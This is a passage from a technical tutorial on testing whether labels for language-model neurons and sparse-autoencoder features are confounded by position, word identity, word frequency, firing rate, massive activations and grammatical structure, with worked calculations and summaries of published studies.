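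The mutual information measures how much knowing the position reduces uncertainty about whether the neuron fires, and it is zero if the neuron fires at the same rate everywhere. The factor $1/T$ is correct only because every text has the full length, which makes all positions equally common. Equal lengths also remove a confound. In a collection of texts with mixed lengths, late positions come only from long documents, so a neuron that responds to something typical of long documents would seem to respond to position.

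Voita and colleagues counted a neuron as positional if $I$ exceeded 0.05. Take a neuron that fires on exactly the first half of the positions. Its overall rate is 0.5, every position contributes $\ln 2$, and it scores 0.69. A neuron that fires at a rate of 0.6 in the first half and 0.4 in the second scores

$$0.6 \ln\frac{0.6}{0.5} + 0.4 \ln\frac{0.4}{0.5} \approx 0.02,$$

so it fails the test, as it probably should.

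The threshold misses neurons that rarely fire. Mutual information can't exceed the uncertainty in the firing, $H(f) = -f\ln f - (1-f)\ln(1-f)$, where $f$ is the fraction of tokens on which the neuron fires. For a neuron that fires on 0.5% of tokens, this maximum is about 0.03. A neuron that fires only on the first ten tokens of every text therefore scores 0.03 and fails, although position explains its behaviour completely. It would have to fire on at least the first 18 tokens to pass. Using base-2 logarithms raises the maximum at 0.5% to only 0.045, which is still too low. Most SAE features fire on far fewer than 0.5% of tokens. In the largest SAE of Templeton and colleagues, which has 34 million features and fewer than 300 active per token, the average feature fires on about one token in 100,000.

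Dividing $I$ by $H(f)$ fixes this. The ten-token neuron then scores 1, and the neuron with rates of 0.6 and 0.4 scores 0.03. But the ratio needs more data, because an estimate of mutual information from $n$ texts is too high by about $1/(2n)$ on average. With ten texts, a neuron unrelated to position would score about 0.05 by chance. A simple safeguard is to shift each text's record of firings by a random number of positions, recompute the score many times, and compare the real score with the results.

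The threshold may also have affected Voita and colleagues' conclusion that larger models depend less on absolute position. Small OPT models had many "oscillatory" neurons, which fire in regular bands of positions. In the second layer of the smallest model, the bands of ten such neurons interlock to cover every position. The larger models had none and relied on broader patterns, such as firing only after a certain point. But the live neurons in larger models also fire less often, which lowers the highest score they can reach, so the test may have missed some that respond to position. The absence of oscillatory neurons is harder to explain this way, since a neuron that fires in bands across the whole text fires often.

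A neuron can have high mutual information with position without responding to position itself. Documents tend to open with titles and introductions, so a neuron that detects introductions will also favour early positions. In OPT, the best evidence against this explanation is that the strongest neurons always fired or never fired across whole ranges of positions, and showed the same pattern on encyclopaedia articles, mathematics and code. It is hard to think of content that all three would share at the same positions. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, used the same procedure on GPT-2 and found similar neurons concentrated in the first three layers.

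A unit may instead track the token's distance from a nearer landmark. For the dense SAE features in Gemma 2 2B, Sun and colleagues measured the distance from the last full stop, the last newline and the start of the text, as stand-ins for position in the sentence, paragraph and document. Over 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens, they computed Spearman's rank correlation between each distance and the component of the model's activation vector along the feature's output direction. Unlike the feature's activation, this component still varies when the feature is silent. They counted a feature as tracking a landmark if the correlation was above 0.4 or below −0.4. Features that track position in the sentence or paragraph were common before layer 10, and features that track position in the document appeared throughout the model.

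Rank correlation detects a steady rise or fall but can miss other patterns. If a neuron fires only in the middle third of a text, the rank correlation between its activation and position is about zero, but their mutual information is 0.64. It therefore makes sense to compute both.

The correlation also cannot separate landmarks that occur together. Full stops usually come just before newlines, so features that correlated with the distance from one also correlated with the distance from the other. Sun and colleagues learned more by adding formatting newlines inside a paragraph. In the example they show, a layer 5 feature that is active at the start of paragraphs did not respond to the extra newlines. They had found the feature by its correlation with distance from the last newline, but it seems to follow real paragraph breaks.

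### Do newer models need this check?

OPT and GPT-2 add a vector for each position to the token's vector before the first layer, which helps explain why some neurons respond to position. Most newer models use rotary encodings, which make attention depend on the distance between two tokens and should hide how far either token is from the start of the text. *Deconstructing Positional Information* (2025) reports that removing the position vectors from the activations of a model with the older design lowered its accuracy consistently more than removing random vectors of the same length. In a model that had both these vectors and rotary encodings, the difference vanished after layer 2.

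Absolute position still affects rotary models, however. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, traced the effect to two sources in three such models. First, a token divides its attention among itself and the tokens before it, and the shares must add up to one, so an early token splits its attention among fewer tokens than a late one. Second, the first token can attend only to itself, and many later tokens read from it. The effect is strongest at the first five positions, about four times weaker over the next seven, about half that strength up to position 25, and small after that. It was about as large on random tokens as on natural text. The Gemma 2 model in which Sun and colleagues found features for position in the document also uses rotary encodings. A position check is therefore still worthwhile for any current model,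 with particular care over the first 25 tokens.

### Moving the passage

The most direct test keeps the passage the same and changes its position:

1. Choose several passages on which the unit fires, and decide which token's activation to record.
2. Insert $k$ tokens of neutral text before the passage, with $k$ equal to, say, 0, 25, 100 and 400.
3. Repeat with several fillers on unrelated subjects, such as a weather report, a recipe and a set of opening hours.
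4. End every filler with a paragraph break, so that the passage still opens a paragraph.
5. Plot the activation against $k$, with one line for each filler.

If the activation changes with $k$ in the same way for every filler, the unit is sensitive to position. If the lines are flat but at different heights, the filler's content affects the unit, perhaps because the "neutral" text contains something related to the concept. A drop between $k = 0$ and $k = 25$ followed by a flat line probably reflects the peculiarities of the first few tokens and is weak evidence about the label. This may partly explain why the features that Tian and colleagues tested failed more often on texts with five or fewer tokens before the key word. When Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues tested how single neurons affect attention, they used only tokens from the second half of each text to avoid spurious effects from short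 contexts.

In models that have a marker at the start of the text, the filler should go after it. Later tokens direct a large share of their attention to this marker, and Ruscio and colleagues found that when they moved it to position 8, the attention followed. Putting the filler before the marker would therefore move the marker as well as the text being tested. Qwen-2.5-3B has no such marker, and whatever token comes first plays the same role. Some of its attention heads then pass on the identity of that first token. For one head in layer 5, the first token explained 91% of the variance in the main component of the head's output. In a model like this, every input, with or without filler, should start with the same token.

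The same approach can test for position within a sentence. "The committee, which met on Tuesday, apologised" puts the verb five or six tokens further from the start than "The committee apologised". Pairing each of several distances with both apologising and non-apologising verbs gives a crossed design like the one for "sorry", with distance as the cue.

### Word identity

Voita and colleagues also looked for neurons that detect particular tokens regardless of context. A neuron qualified as a token detector if it passed three steps:

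1. At most five distinct tokens account for at least 95% of the neuron's firings.
2. Of the tokens that trigger the neuron, keep those on which it fires at least 95% of the time they occur.
3. The tokens that remain must together account for at least 95% of the neuron's firings.

Steps 2 and 3 treat the neuron as a detector of this short list of tokens. Step 2 requires a sensitivity of at least 0.95 for each token, and step 3 requires a precision of at least 0.95. The researchers excluded the beginning-of-text marker because many neurons fired mostly on it.

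In OPT-66b, the largest model, 5,351 neurons met the criteria. Most of them detect variants of one word. One neuron in layer 10 fires on "school", "School", "schools" and "schooling". Nearly all its top-activating passages presumably concern education, so a reader who saw only those could understandably label it "education". But tokens outside that list, including "teacher", "pupil" and "exam", account for at most one in twenty of its firings. Another neuron in the same layer fires on "he", "him" and "himself", and could just as easily be mislabelled "men".

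The 95% rule is less reliable for tokens that occur rarely in the sample. If a token occurs 20 times and the neuron fires every time, the true rate could be as low as 0.86, since a neuron with that rate would fire 20 times out of 20 about 5% of the time. Rare tokens need a larger sample or sentences written to include them.

Token detectors are an extreme case, and a test that measures how much of a unit's behaviour a word explains is more useful for the rest. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues wrote several hundred yes-or-no descriptions of a token, such as "is in capitals" or "contains a digit", and computed how much each one reduces the variance of a neuron's activation. If $v$ is the activation, $y$ is 1 on tokens that fit the description and 0 elsewhere, and $\beta$ is the share of tokens that fit, the score is

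$$1 - \frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2(v \mid y=0) + \beta\,\sigma^2(v \mid y=1)}{\sigma^2(v)}.$$

The numerator is the variance left within the two groups, so the score is 1 if the description fully determines the activation and 0 if the two groups have the same average. The score equals the square of the correlation between $y$ and $v$. Unlike a count of firings, it needs no threshold. This matters in GPT-2 because its neurons use a smooth activation function and almost never output exactly zero.

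Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on the token "on", which makes up 1% of a text, and 0 elsewhere. The description "is the token 'on'" scores 1. If the neuron also has an activation of 5 on an unrelated 1% of tokens, the score falls to about 0.49. A score near one half can therefore mean that the description is exactly right about half of the neuron's activity and doesn't cover the rest, and the only way to find out is to look at the remaining activations.

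The researchers applied their tests to neurons that recur across five GPT-2 models trained from different random starting points. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons met their criterion. These neurons fell into families, three of which bear on confounds:

- **Unigram neurons** fire on one particular word or part of a word, mostly in the first two layers. They were the most common type. A word such as "on" has up to four tokens, with and without a capital and with and without a preceding space, and some neurons respond to only some of them.
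- **Previous-token neurons** depend on the token before the current one, and appear mostly in layers 4 to 6. One fires when the previous token contains a comma. The researchers found this family by running the unigram tests again with every label shifted by one token.
- **Position neurons** are the ones that turned up with the mutual-information test.

The shifted test takes almost no extra work, and it would have been informative for the "days of the week" neuron that Huang and colleagues examined, which seemed to depend on a preceding "on". The families come from the roughly 1% of neurons that recur across models, so their relative sizes may differ among the other 99%.

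A more open-ended version of the test needs no descriptions. It averages the unit's activation over all occurrences of each token in the vocabulary, then ranks the tokens by that average. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) did this in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* for neurons in the Pythia models that seemed to recognise the names of particular kinds of athlete. Most fired on many kinds of words connected with the sport, including names, while the "hockey player" neuron appeared to be a neuron for Canada.

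These averages also give an upper limit on what word identity can explain. A researcher can estimate it by using each token's average from one half of the data to predict the activations in the other half, then computing the share of variance the predictions explain. If that share is 0.95, little is left for context to explain. Without the split, a token that occurs only once would predict its own activation perfectly.

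The most informative test words are those that occur both with and without the concept. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues compared activations on the same token in different programming languages and found a neuron that fires on "return" only in Go code. The same test works for a neuron labelled "French text", using words that French shares with English, such as "table", "six" or "route". If the neuron fires on "table" in both languages or in neither, its firing on that word doesn't depend on the language. If it fires on the word only in French sentences, it must be using the context, though it may be responding only to a nearby accented letter.

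### Word identity in SAE features

SAE features are particularly prone to reduce to single words because of how SAEs are trained. An SAE is trained to rebuild activations accurately on average, and a few tokens and short phrases make up much of any text. *Tokenized SAEs* (Dooms and Wilhelm, 2025) found that some phrases in a standard training dataset were more than a million times as common as others. A token's activation vector is also fairly predictable from that token and the two before it, even in the later layers of GPT-2 small. An SAE can therefore do well by memorising the vectors for common words. Dooms and Wilhelm estimated that 35% to 45% of the features in a widely used GPT-2 SAE mainly rebuild common single tokens, and that almost 70% rebuild common pairs.

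Their test is easy to copy. It runs the model on each token in the vocabulary alone, after the opening marker, and records which features fire strongly. If a feature fires on "apologise" in isolation, it can fire without an actual apology in the text. A lone token sits at the second position, where activations are least typical, so it would be safer to repeat the test with the token in the middle of unrelated text.

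Dooms and Wilhelm also changed the SAE by adding a table with one learned vector for each token, so that the features no longer had to rebuild the token. Fewer than 5% of the features in the new SAEs fired on any single token in isolation. In a blind rating of 20 features per SAE, the new features seemed to represent more complex patterns. For one SAE design, they averaged 3.0 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.7 without the table. Dooms and Wilhelm note that the sample is too small for the difference to mean much.

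Word identity and position are worth checking together, because one may explain a unit's activity when the other doesn't. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measures the entropy of the tokens on which a feature fires and the entropy of their positions. One feature had a token entropy of only 1.45 bits because it fired mostly on full stops and newlines, which makes it an end-of-sentence detector. Another had a token entropy of 6.32 bits, as high as if it fired equally on 80 different tokens. Its most frequent tokens were "In", "M", "#", "package" and "F", which have no meaning in common, so a reader would probably have called it polysemantic. But its position entropy was low, and it fired at the beginning of a text or sentence, whatever the token was.

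### How common a word is

Frequency can refer to how common a word is in text or to how often a unit fires, and the two cause different problems.

A neuron labelled "medical terms" might have top-activating examples that contain "nephritis", "catheter" and "stent". These words are all rare, so a unit that responds to rare words in general could produce the same list. Rare words also tend to be longer and split into more tokens, and the model has been trained on fewer examples of them. For SAE features, Dooms and Wilhelm also found that the SAE reconstructed the activations of rare tokens less accurately. Comparing the medical words with random words from running text would not separate the two explanations, because most of the random words would be common ones like "the" and "of".

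The remedy is to compare each concept word with a control word that is equally common:

1. Count how often every word occurs in a large collection, as similar as possible to the model's training text.
2. For each concept word, find words that lack the concept, have a similar count (say within 20%) and split into the same number of tokens.
3. Put both words into the same sentence frames.
4. Compare the activations on the last token of each word.

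Suppose the neuron's mean activation is 4.0 on medical words, 0.3 on random words and 3.4 on non-medical words of similar frequency, such as "trebuchet" and "isthmus" (the numbers are invented). The mean for medical words is 3.7 higher than for random words, but only 0.6 higher than for the frequency-matched words. Rarity, or something correlated with it, accounts for 3.1 of the 3.7, or about 84%.

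Frequency needs to be matched for tokens as well as words. "Nephritis" is rare, but its pieces also occur in other words and may be common. "On" at the start of a sentence is a different token from "on" in the middle of one, and has its own count. Frequency also depends on the text used for counting, since "return" is an ordinary word in news articles but one of the most common words in computer code. If the training text isn't public, a mixture of several kinds of text is a reasonable substitute.

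Some concepts have no possible frequency-matched controls. No other English word is as common as "the", so matching cannot separate a response to the word "the" from a response to the most common word. When most members of a concept are common words, as with prepositions, the tester may have to drop the most frequent ones and restrict the conclusion to the rest.

### How often a unit fires

A unit's firing rate affects almost every score in this field, so comparing the scores of two units with different rates can be misleading. The simplest example is the label "any text", which covers every input. Its precision is 1, and its sensitivity equals the unit's firing rate $\gamma$, so

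$$F_1 = \frac{2\gamma}{1+\gamma}.$$

A meaningless label that matches every token gets an F1 of 0.46 for a dense feature that fires on 30% of tokens, but only 0.002 for a feature that fires on one token in a thousand. An F1 of 0.5 is therefore poor for the first feature but impressive for the second.

Rarity also explains why AUC failed the extra-labels test of Oikarinen and colleagues. Every score except precision passed that test for simulated units that fire on more than 10% of inputs. In their version of AUC, the label ranks the inputs. If a concept appears in a fraction $\gamma$ of inputs, doubling the labels adds false ones to only about $\gamma$ of the silent inputs, so AUC falls by about $\gamma/2$. For a concept in one input out of a thousand, AUC is still 0.9995 when half of the labeled inputs lack the concept.

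Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues found a neuron that seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers. Its F1 was above 0.95 on a test set that paired title tokens with random other tokens. In raw text, however, less than half of its activations were on titles, and the rest were on section headings. Headings are so rare that the random tokens hardly ever included one, so activating on headings barely lowered the neuron's F1.

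The negative examples in a test set determine which rival explanations a score can exclude. For a neuron that might represent politicians, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues point out that a test set of only people's names can't distinguish "politician" from "anything political", while a set of politicians' names and random words can't distinguish "politician" from "person". A good set needs enough hard negatives of both kinds, such as other people's names and political text without names, to affect the score. The researcher can then reweight them to their natural frequency when estimating precision.

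Estimates are also less certain for units that rarely fire. A unit that fires on one token in 100,000 fires about 50 times in five million tokens. If the concept is present for 40 of those firings, precision is 0.8 with a standard error of nearly 0.06, and the error is larger if several firings come from the same document.

### Massive activations

Some SAE features look important because a few tokens, often the first, dominate the model's activations. At those tokens, a few coordinates take extremely large values, known as massive activations, which the model uses to attract the attention of later tokens. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show that these values cause 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the activations to lie along a single direction, the first principal component (PC1), in the middle layers of ten language models.

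An SAE has to rebuild PC1 before anything else, and it can do so in many ways. Suppose the PC1 part of an activation vector has length $A$. One feature whose output direction points along PC1 can rebuild it with an activation of $A$. So can two features with the directions

$$d_1 = (\cos\theta, \sin\theta), \qquad d_2 = (\cos\theta, -\sin\theta),$$

where the first coordinate is along PC1. With $\theta = 60°$ and an activation of $A$ on each, the first coordinates add up to $A$ and the second ones cancel. A TopK SAE limits only how many features are active, so it has no reason to prefer one solution over the other. Two SAEs trained from different random starts usually find different ones.

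Delisle and Tan call the partly aligned features tiles. Each model had between 38 and 106 of them, about 1% of all features that fire. A common way to measure a feature's importance is to set it to zero and record how much worse the model's predictions become, but this measure is misleading for tiles. If one of the two features above is set to zero, half of the PC1 part is lost, and nothing cancels the other feature's sideways component, of length $0.87A$. In four models, removing only the sideways part of the most important features did 88% to 100% as much damage as removing the whole features. The damage comes mostly from breaking the cancellation and doesn't show that the feature represents something the model needs.

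The researchers checked this by training a second SAE from another random start. They counted a feature as shared if some feature in the second SAE had an output direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. In the five models with the strongest effect, on average between 43.5 and 48 of the 50 most important features had no match in the second SAE, against 19 to 27 of 50 random features. Researchers often pick features to interpret by importance, and in these models they would mostly be labeling features that the second SAE did not reproduce.

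PC1 also distorts the usual measure of an SAE's accuracy. If it accounts for a share $w_1$ of the variance and the SAE rebuilds it almost perfectly, then

$$\frac{\text{share of the other variance left unexplained}}{\text{share of all variance left unexplained}} \approx \frac{1}{1-w_1}.$$

For Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of all variance but left 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained, a ratio of roughly 890.

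In the affected models, training the SAE on activations without PC1 and adding PC1 back afterwards raised the proportion of the top 50 features that recur from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Labels for the most important features also became more accurate in several models. In Pythia-1.4B, the AUC for using a label to separate passages that activate the feature from random ones (0.5 is guessing) rose from 0.55 to 0.73 with one pair of explaining and scoring models, and from 0.67 to 0.74 with their roles reversed. The AUC fell in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

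For an existing SAE, a check that takes less work is to compute the squared cosine similarity between each feature's output direction and PC1. Importance scores are suspect for features with a similarity of 0.01 or above. Excluding these features, which made up at most 4% of the total, brought the recurrence of the remaining top 50 to between 77.5% and 96%.

Ignoring the first token is not always enough. In Llama-3.1-8B, excluding the first position cut PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 3%, and the tiles fired almost only at that position, so a position check would have caught them. In Qwen-2.5-7B, PC1's share was still 99.7% after the same exclusion. Some SAEs need no correction. The top features of SAEs trained on the two Gemma 2 models recurred 87% and 92% of the time, and in the typical SAE from the public Gemma Scope and Llama Scope collections, the error outside PC1 was only 2%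 to 5% higher than the total error. SAEs trained with a penalty on the size of the activations, like those of Templeton and colleagues, should be less vulnerable, because the penalty is $2A$ in total for the two features above and $A$ for a single aligned one. In the experiments of Delisle and Tan, SAEs with this type of penalty had 95% to 100% of their top features in common.

### When the correlate is part of the concept

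A correlation with position, word identity or frequency does not always count against a label. Suppose every text in a collection opens with a ten-token title, and a neuron has an activation of 5 on title tokens and 0 elsewhere. Its average activation is 5 at the first ten positions and 0 after them. Subtracting the average at each position to control for position leaves 0 everywhere, so a perfect title detector looks like a pure position neuron. Both hypotheses predict the same activations on this collection, so no statistical adjustment can distinguish them. Researchers can distinguish them by testing the neuron on texts without titles and on texts with titles partway through, such as in a bibliography.

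Sun and colleagues argue that it is useful for a model to track how far it is into a sentence, because it needs this information to predict the full stop. If the position check finds a unit that does this, the unit should get a new label, such as "start of a sentence", rather than be discarded.

Word identity is harder to control for. French text consists of French words, so the average activation for each word would explain much of the behaviour of even a perfect French detector, and that result alone is no objection to the label "French text". Words that French shares with English are a fairer test, because the label predicts that the neuron's response to them depends on the surrounding language, and a list of French words does not. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues found a French neuron that also fired on French names in other languages, which are false positives if the label is read strictly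 but not if it is read as "things associated with France". They add that such rare exceptions are hard to find, and that proving a neuron has only one meaning would require first settling what counts as French.

Matching control words on frequency can remove a real signal. If the claimed concept is "technical vocabulary", words as rare as "nephritis" and "stent" are often technical terms from other fields, such as "trebuchet" from military engineering and "isthmus" from geography. The controls then share the concept, so the matched contrast shrinks towards zero and a correct label fails. For this label, the controls should be rare non-technical words, such as "flummoxed" or "higgledy-piggledy", which have to be chosen by hand.

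## Checking for syntax and for concepts that occur together

A word's grammatical role depends on the rest of the sentence, unlike its position, identity or frequency. Grammar also usually correlates with meaning. Subjects tend to be the people or things that act, and plural nouns tend to refer to several things. So on most text, a neuron that responds to grammar will also seem to respond to meaning, and vice versa.

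### Grammar that looks like meaning

Suppose a neuron's top-activating examples suggest the label "someone taking action". The neuron may instead fire on grammatical subjects. Passive sentences distinguish the two explanations. The chef acts in "The critic was praised by the chef" but not in "The critic praised the chef", and is the subject of neither. A neuron for acting should fire on "chef" only in the passive sentence, and a neuron for subjects should not fire on it in either.

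Comparing activations on "critic" would not distinguish the two roles, because the sentences are identical up to and including that word. A test of grammatical role has to record the activation at a later token, once the model has processed enough of the sentence to determine the role.

The opposite mistake is to label a neuron "plural nouns" when it responds to the idea of several things. Words whose grammatical form doesn't match their meaning can test for this. "Scissors" and "trousers" are plural in form but name one object, while "crowd" and "furniture" are singular in form but refer to many. A neuron for grammatical form should fire on "scissors" and not on "crowd". English has few such words, so a tester may have to use nearly all of them.

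### Subject and nearest noun

An English verb in the present tense agrees in number with its subject, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". The subject is usually the nearest noun before the verb, so a neuron that seems to track the subject's number may be tracking the nearest noun's number instead. A crossed design separates these possibilities by placing a phrase with a second noun between the subject and the verb and varying the number of each noun independently. The activations below are invented examples for the last token before the verb.

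| Beginning of sentence | Correct verb | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key to the cabinet | is | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| The key to the cabinets | is | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| The keys to the cabinet | are | 4.6 | 0.5 |
| The keys to the cabinets | are | 5.0 | 5.1 |

If a researcher tested only sentences whose nouns match, the difference between plural and singular would be 4.9 for both neurons. The full table gives, for neuron A,

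$$\text{subject: } \frac{(4.6-0.1)+(5.0-0.4)}{2} = 4.55, \qquad \text{nearest noun: } \frac{(0.4-0.1)+(5.0-4.6)}{2} = 0.35.$$

For neuron B the two effects are 0.3 and 4.6, so it follows the nearest noun.

The four sentences don't yet show that neuron A responds to plural subjects, because the subject is also the first noun in each of them. The neuron may be responding to a plural first noun instead. Adding a noun before the subject, as in "In the gardens, the key to the cabinet", tests this. Relative clauses provide another arrangement, as in "The guards that the doctor liked", where the noun nearest the upcoming main verb is "doctor", the subject of "liked".

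Researchers have used agreement to test language models since at least 2016, when Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg studied it in recurrent networks, which read one word at a time and carry an internal state forward from each word to the next. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) examined single units in one type of recurrent network, the LSTM, in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*. They found that two "number units" were mostly responsible for tracking number over long distances. Other units, which they separately showed to track sentence structure, partly controlled those two. A follow-up, *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020), reported that the activation of one such syntax unit followed the span from the main subject to its verb across various sentence constructions.

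### An agreement circuit in a transformer

A transformer has no state that passes from word to word, but attention can copy a subject's number to the position where the model predicts the verb. Different neurons may therefore handle number at the subject and at that later position. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, found this division in Pythia-1B, which has about 131,000 MLP neurons. Their main test sentences had the form "The guard near the doctors", with singular and plural balanced for both nouns, and the two sentences in each pair differed only in the subject's number. In 94.8% of pairs, the trained model preferred the correct verb in both sentences. Its errors came from sentences whose two nouns differed in number.

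They measured the model's preference as the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the right and wrong verbs. The average was 3.48, or odds of about 32 to 1. They then searched for a small set of components that carried this preference and ended with 18 neurons and one attention head. They replaced the activations of these components with those from the paired sentence, whose subject had the opposite number (singular or plural). This moved the preference from +3.48 to −2.29, which is 83% of the way to a complete reversal at −3.48.

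Ten of the neurons act at the subject. Yao and colleagues tested them on 447 pairs of singular and plural nouns and on 144 other words, each after "The" at the start of a text. Average activations were about −0.1 on singular nouns, between −0.1 and 0 on the other words, and between 1.0 and 3.6 on plural nouns. The researchers call them plural detectors, a suitably modest label. A noun straight after an opening "The" is nearly always the subject, so this test could not distinguish neurons that respond to any plural noun from neurons that respond only to plural subjects.

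The other eight neurons act at the last word before the verb. One of them, in layer 14, averaged 2.88 after plural subjects and −0.06 after singular ones. The nearest noun was singular and plural equally often in both groups, so whether that noun was singular or plural cannot explain the difference. The label "plural subject" is much better supported for this neuron than for the ten earlier ones, though the published averages do not show whether its response weakens when the subject and the nearest noun differ in number.

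Changes to the template showed a limit of that label. The swap still went 81% to 88% of the way when the researchers added adjectives or opening phrases, and 82% on 80 pairs built from Wikipedia sentences. But when an adverb followed the second noun ("The guard near the doctors often"), it went only 42% of the way. The model still strongly favored the correct verb, so some of the information about grammatical number must have reached the prediction by another route. The neurons before the verb may be specific to predictions that come straight after a noun, as they did in every sentence of the original template.

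The study's main conclusion is that Pythia-1B learned agreement within the first 2% of its training, but the set of neurons involved kept shrinking afterwards. Controlling half of the effect took about 555 neurons at the subject position at that early stage and about 31 at the end. A different attention head also took over the transfer. A label tested on one version of a model therefore needs retesting on later versions, even if the model's behaviour looks the same.

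### Many constructions at once

Agreement is one of 13 areas of English grammar in BLiMP, a benchmark that Warstadt and colleagues published in 2020. It pairs each grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one that may differ by a single word. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* uses these pairs to look for SAE features that detect broken rules. The study covers six models (GPT-2 small, three sizes of Gemma 3 and two of Qwen3.5), with SAEs at four depths in each. It scores feature $j$ by how much more strongly it fires on the ungrammatical sentences,

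$$\Phi_j = \frac{1}{N\,T}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(z^{\text{bad}}_{i,t,j} - z^{\text{good}}_{i,t,j}\right),$$

where $z$ is the feature's activation on token $t$ of pair $i$. It then sets the highest-scoring features to zero and checks three predictions. Removing a real violation detector should make the ungrammatical sentences more probable, leave the grammatical ones nearly unchanged, and favour the ungrammatical sentences over the grammatical ones. Random features served as the control.

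The first prediction mostly held, but the other two mostly failed. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2, removing the features raised the log-likelihood of ungrammatical sentences by 0.26 and of grammatical ones by 0.23, so the features were barely specific to violations. The features for quantifiers were more specific, with increases of 0.44 and 0.13. Only one of the 13 areas met all three criteria with statistical significance, and only in GPT-2.

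The third criterion is hard to interpret because the formula compares the two sentences' likelihoods after the removal, not how much each likelihood changed. The result therefore depends heavily on which sentence was more likely before the removal. For words such as "ever", which normally need a negative context, the figure was 3.90 after removing the candidate features and 3.82 after removing random ones. The first two criteria don't have this problem, and no model met both of them in more than four areas. The negative conclusion therefore holds for these features, although real detectors could still exist outside the SAEs or be spread over several layers, as the paper acknowledges. The models gave the grammatical sentence the higher likelihood in only 74% to 80% of pairs, so in the rest there may have been no violation signal to find.

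Ungrammatical sentences are also improbable, which is a likely reason the features affected both kinds. Testing the label "ungrammatical" requires sentences that are grammatical but very unlikely, such as Noam Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". If the feature also fires on such sentences, "unexpected wording" is the better label.

Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *LinguaLens*, looked for features that respond to a construction being present, rather than to an error. They covered 145 phenomena, 99 in English and 46 in Chinese, from the past tense to politeness, with 50 pairs for each, and used SAEs on all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. In each pair, $s^+$ contains the phenomenon and $s^-$ is a minimal edit without it. For each feature they estimated

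$$PS = \Pr\left[\text{fires on } s^+ \mid \text{silent on } s^-\right], \qquad PN = \Pr\left[\text{silent on } s^- \mid \text{fires on } s^+\right],$$

and ranked features by the harmonic mean of the two, as F1 does with precision and sensitivity. GPT-4o then checked the activation patterns of the ten best.

The selected features scored well, with an average harmonic mean of 0.82 for English syntax and 0.75 for English word forms. The scores seem to come from the same 50 pairs that were used to pick the features, so they are probably too high. The edits also change words as well as grammar. One example replaces "is eaten" with "eats" to remove a passive, so a feature that responds to the word "is" could score well. Active sentences with "is", such as "The cook is hungry", would be useful hard negatives.

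Changing features had mixed effects on the model's writing. When the researchers strengthened a politeness feature, a judge model found the output more polite in 60% of cases, compared with 32% for random features. Removing a past-tense feature reduced the past tense in 48% of cases, compared with 44% for random features. Jing and colleagues see their combined results as strong evidence that language models have genuine linguistic knowledge. The sentence pairs support the weaker claim that many features distinguish sentences with a construction from nearly identical sentences without it.

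Their Chinese data provide a stricter check. If a feature represents politeness itself rather than English polite phrases, it should also respond to polite Chinese. Across 24 matched phenomena, English and Chinese shared more features for meaning and social use than for word forms and syntax. The two languages' grammars mark these phenomena very differently, so this is roughly the result one would expect if some of the features follow meaning.

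### Parts of speech

A unit may also respond to a whole class of words, such as nouns. Sun and colleagues tested this for their dense features in Gemma 2 2B, using 10,000 sentences from the Brown Corpus, a collection of American English with a part-of-speech tag on every word. For each feature and each tag, they computed the AUC for predicting from the tag whether the feature fires. When the predictor and the outcome are both yes-or-no, this reduces to

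$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1 + h - g}{2},$$

where $h$ is the share of the feature's firing tokens that have the tag and $g$ is the share of its silent tokens that have it.

Single categories such as "verb" predicted firing poorly. A broader class of "meaningful words", which combines nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, gave an AUC of about 0.8 for many dense features in the early layers. A feature would get that score if, for example, meaningful words made up 90% of the tokens it fires on and 30% of the tokens it doesn't, so the class only partly describes what these features respond to.

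Word frequency is a rival explanation, since the words outside the class ("the", "in", "a") are among the most common in English. Testing common meaningful words, such as "time" and "make", and rare grammatical ones, such as "whereupon", would separate the two explanations. For a narrower label such as "verbs", the best test words can also be used as another part of speech. "Walk" is a verb in "They walk home" and a noun in "The walk was long", so word identity can't explain a difference in the neuron's activation on that token.

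### Planting a correlation

In natural text, nobody knows exactly how strongly two concepts are correlated. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by generating 382,459 sentences from a probabilistic grammar, a set of rewriting rules with a probability for each. Each sentence had a known voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). The researchers then set the correlation between two values, such as positive sentiment and science, by repeating the sentences that had both.

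The difficulty this creates is easy to calculate. If each of two properties is present in half of the sentences and their correlation is $\rho$, they disagree in a share

$$d = \frac{1-\rho}{2}$$

of the sentences. At $\rho = 0.5$ this is 25%, and at $\rho = 0.9$ it is 5%. A unit that perfectly tracks the wrong property would then agree with its label on 95% of sentences, and a random sample of 1,000 would include only about 50 that reveal the error.

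Mueller and colleagues ran these sentences through Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, without changing the models, and trained several kinds of SAE on the activations. For each concept, they found the feature whose activation correlated best with it, then averaged those correlations across concepts. They also trained linear probes for comparison.

The probes and one of the SAE designs performed steadily until the planted correlation reached about 0.5, then got worse. Probes did better than the SAEs until the correlation reached about 0.9. The most stable features came from an SAE that learns from the difference between two sentences' activations, and its scores hardly changed even when the two concepts always occurred together. Most features responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features, and a classifier needed about ten of them to reach its full accuracy.

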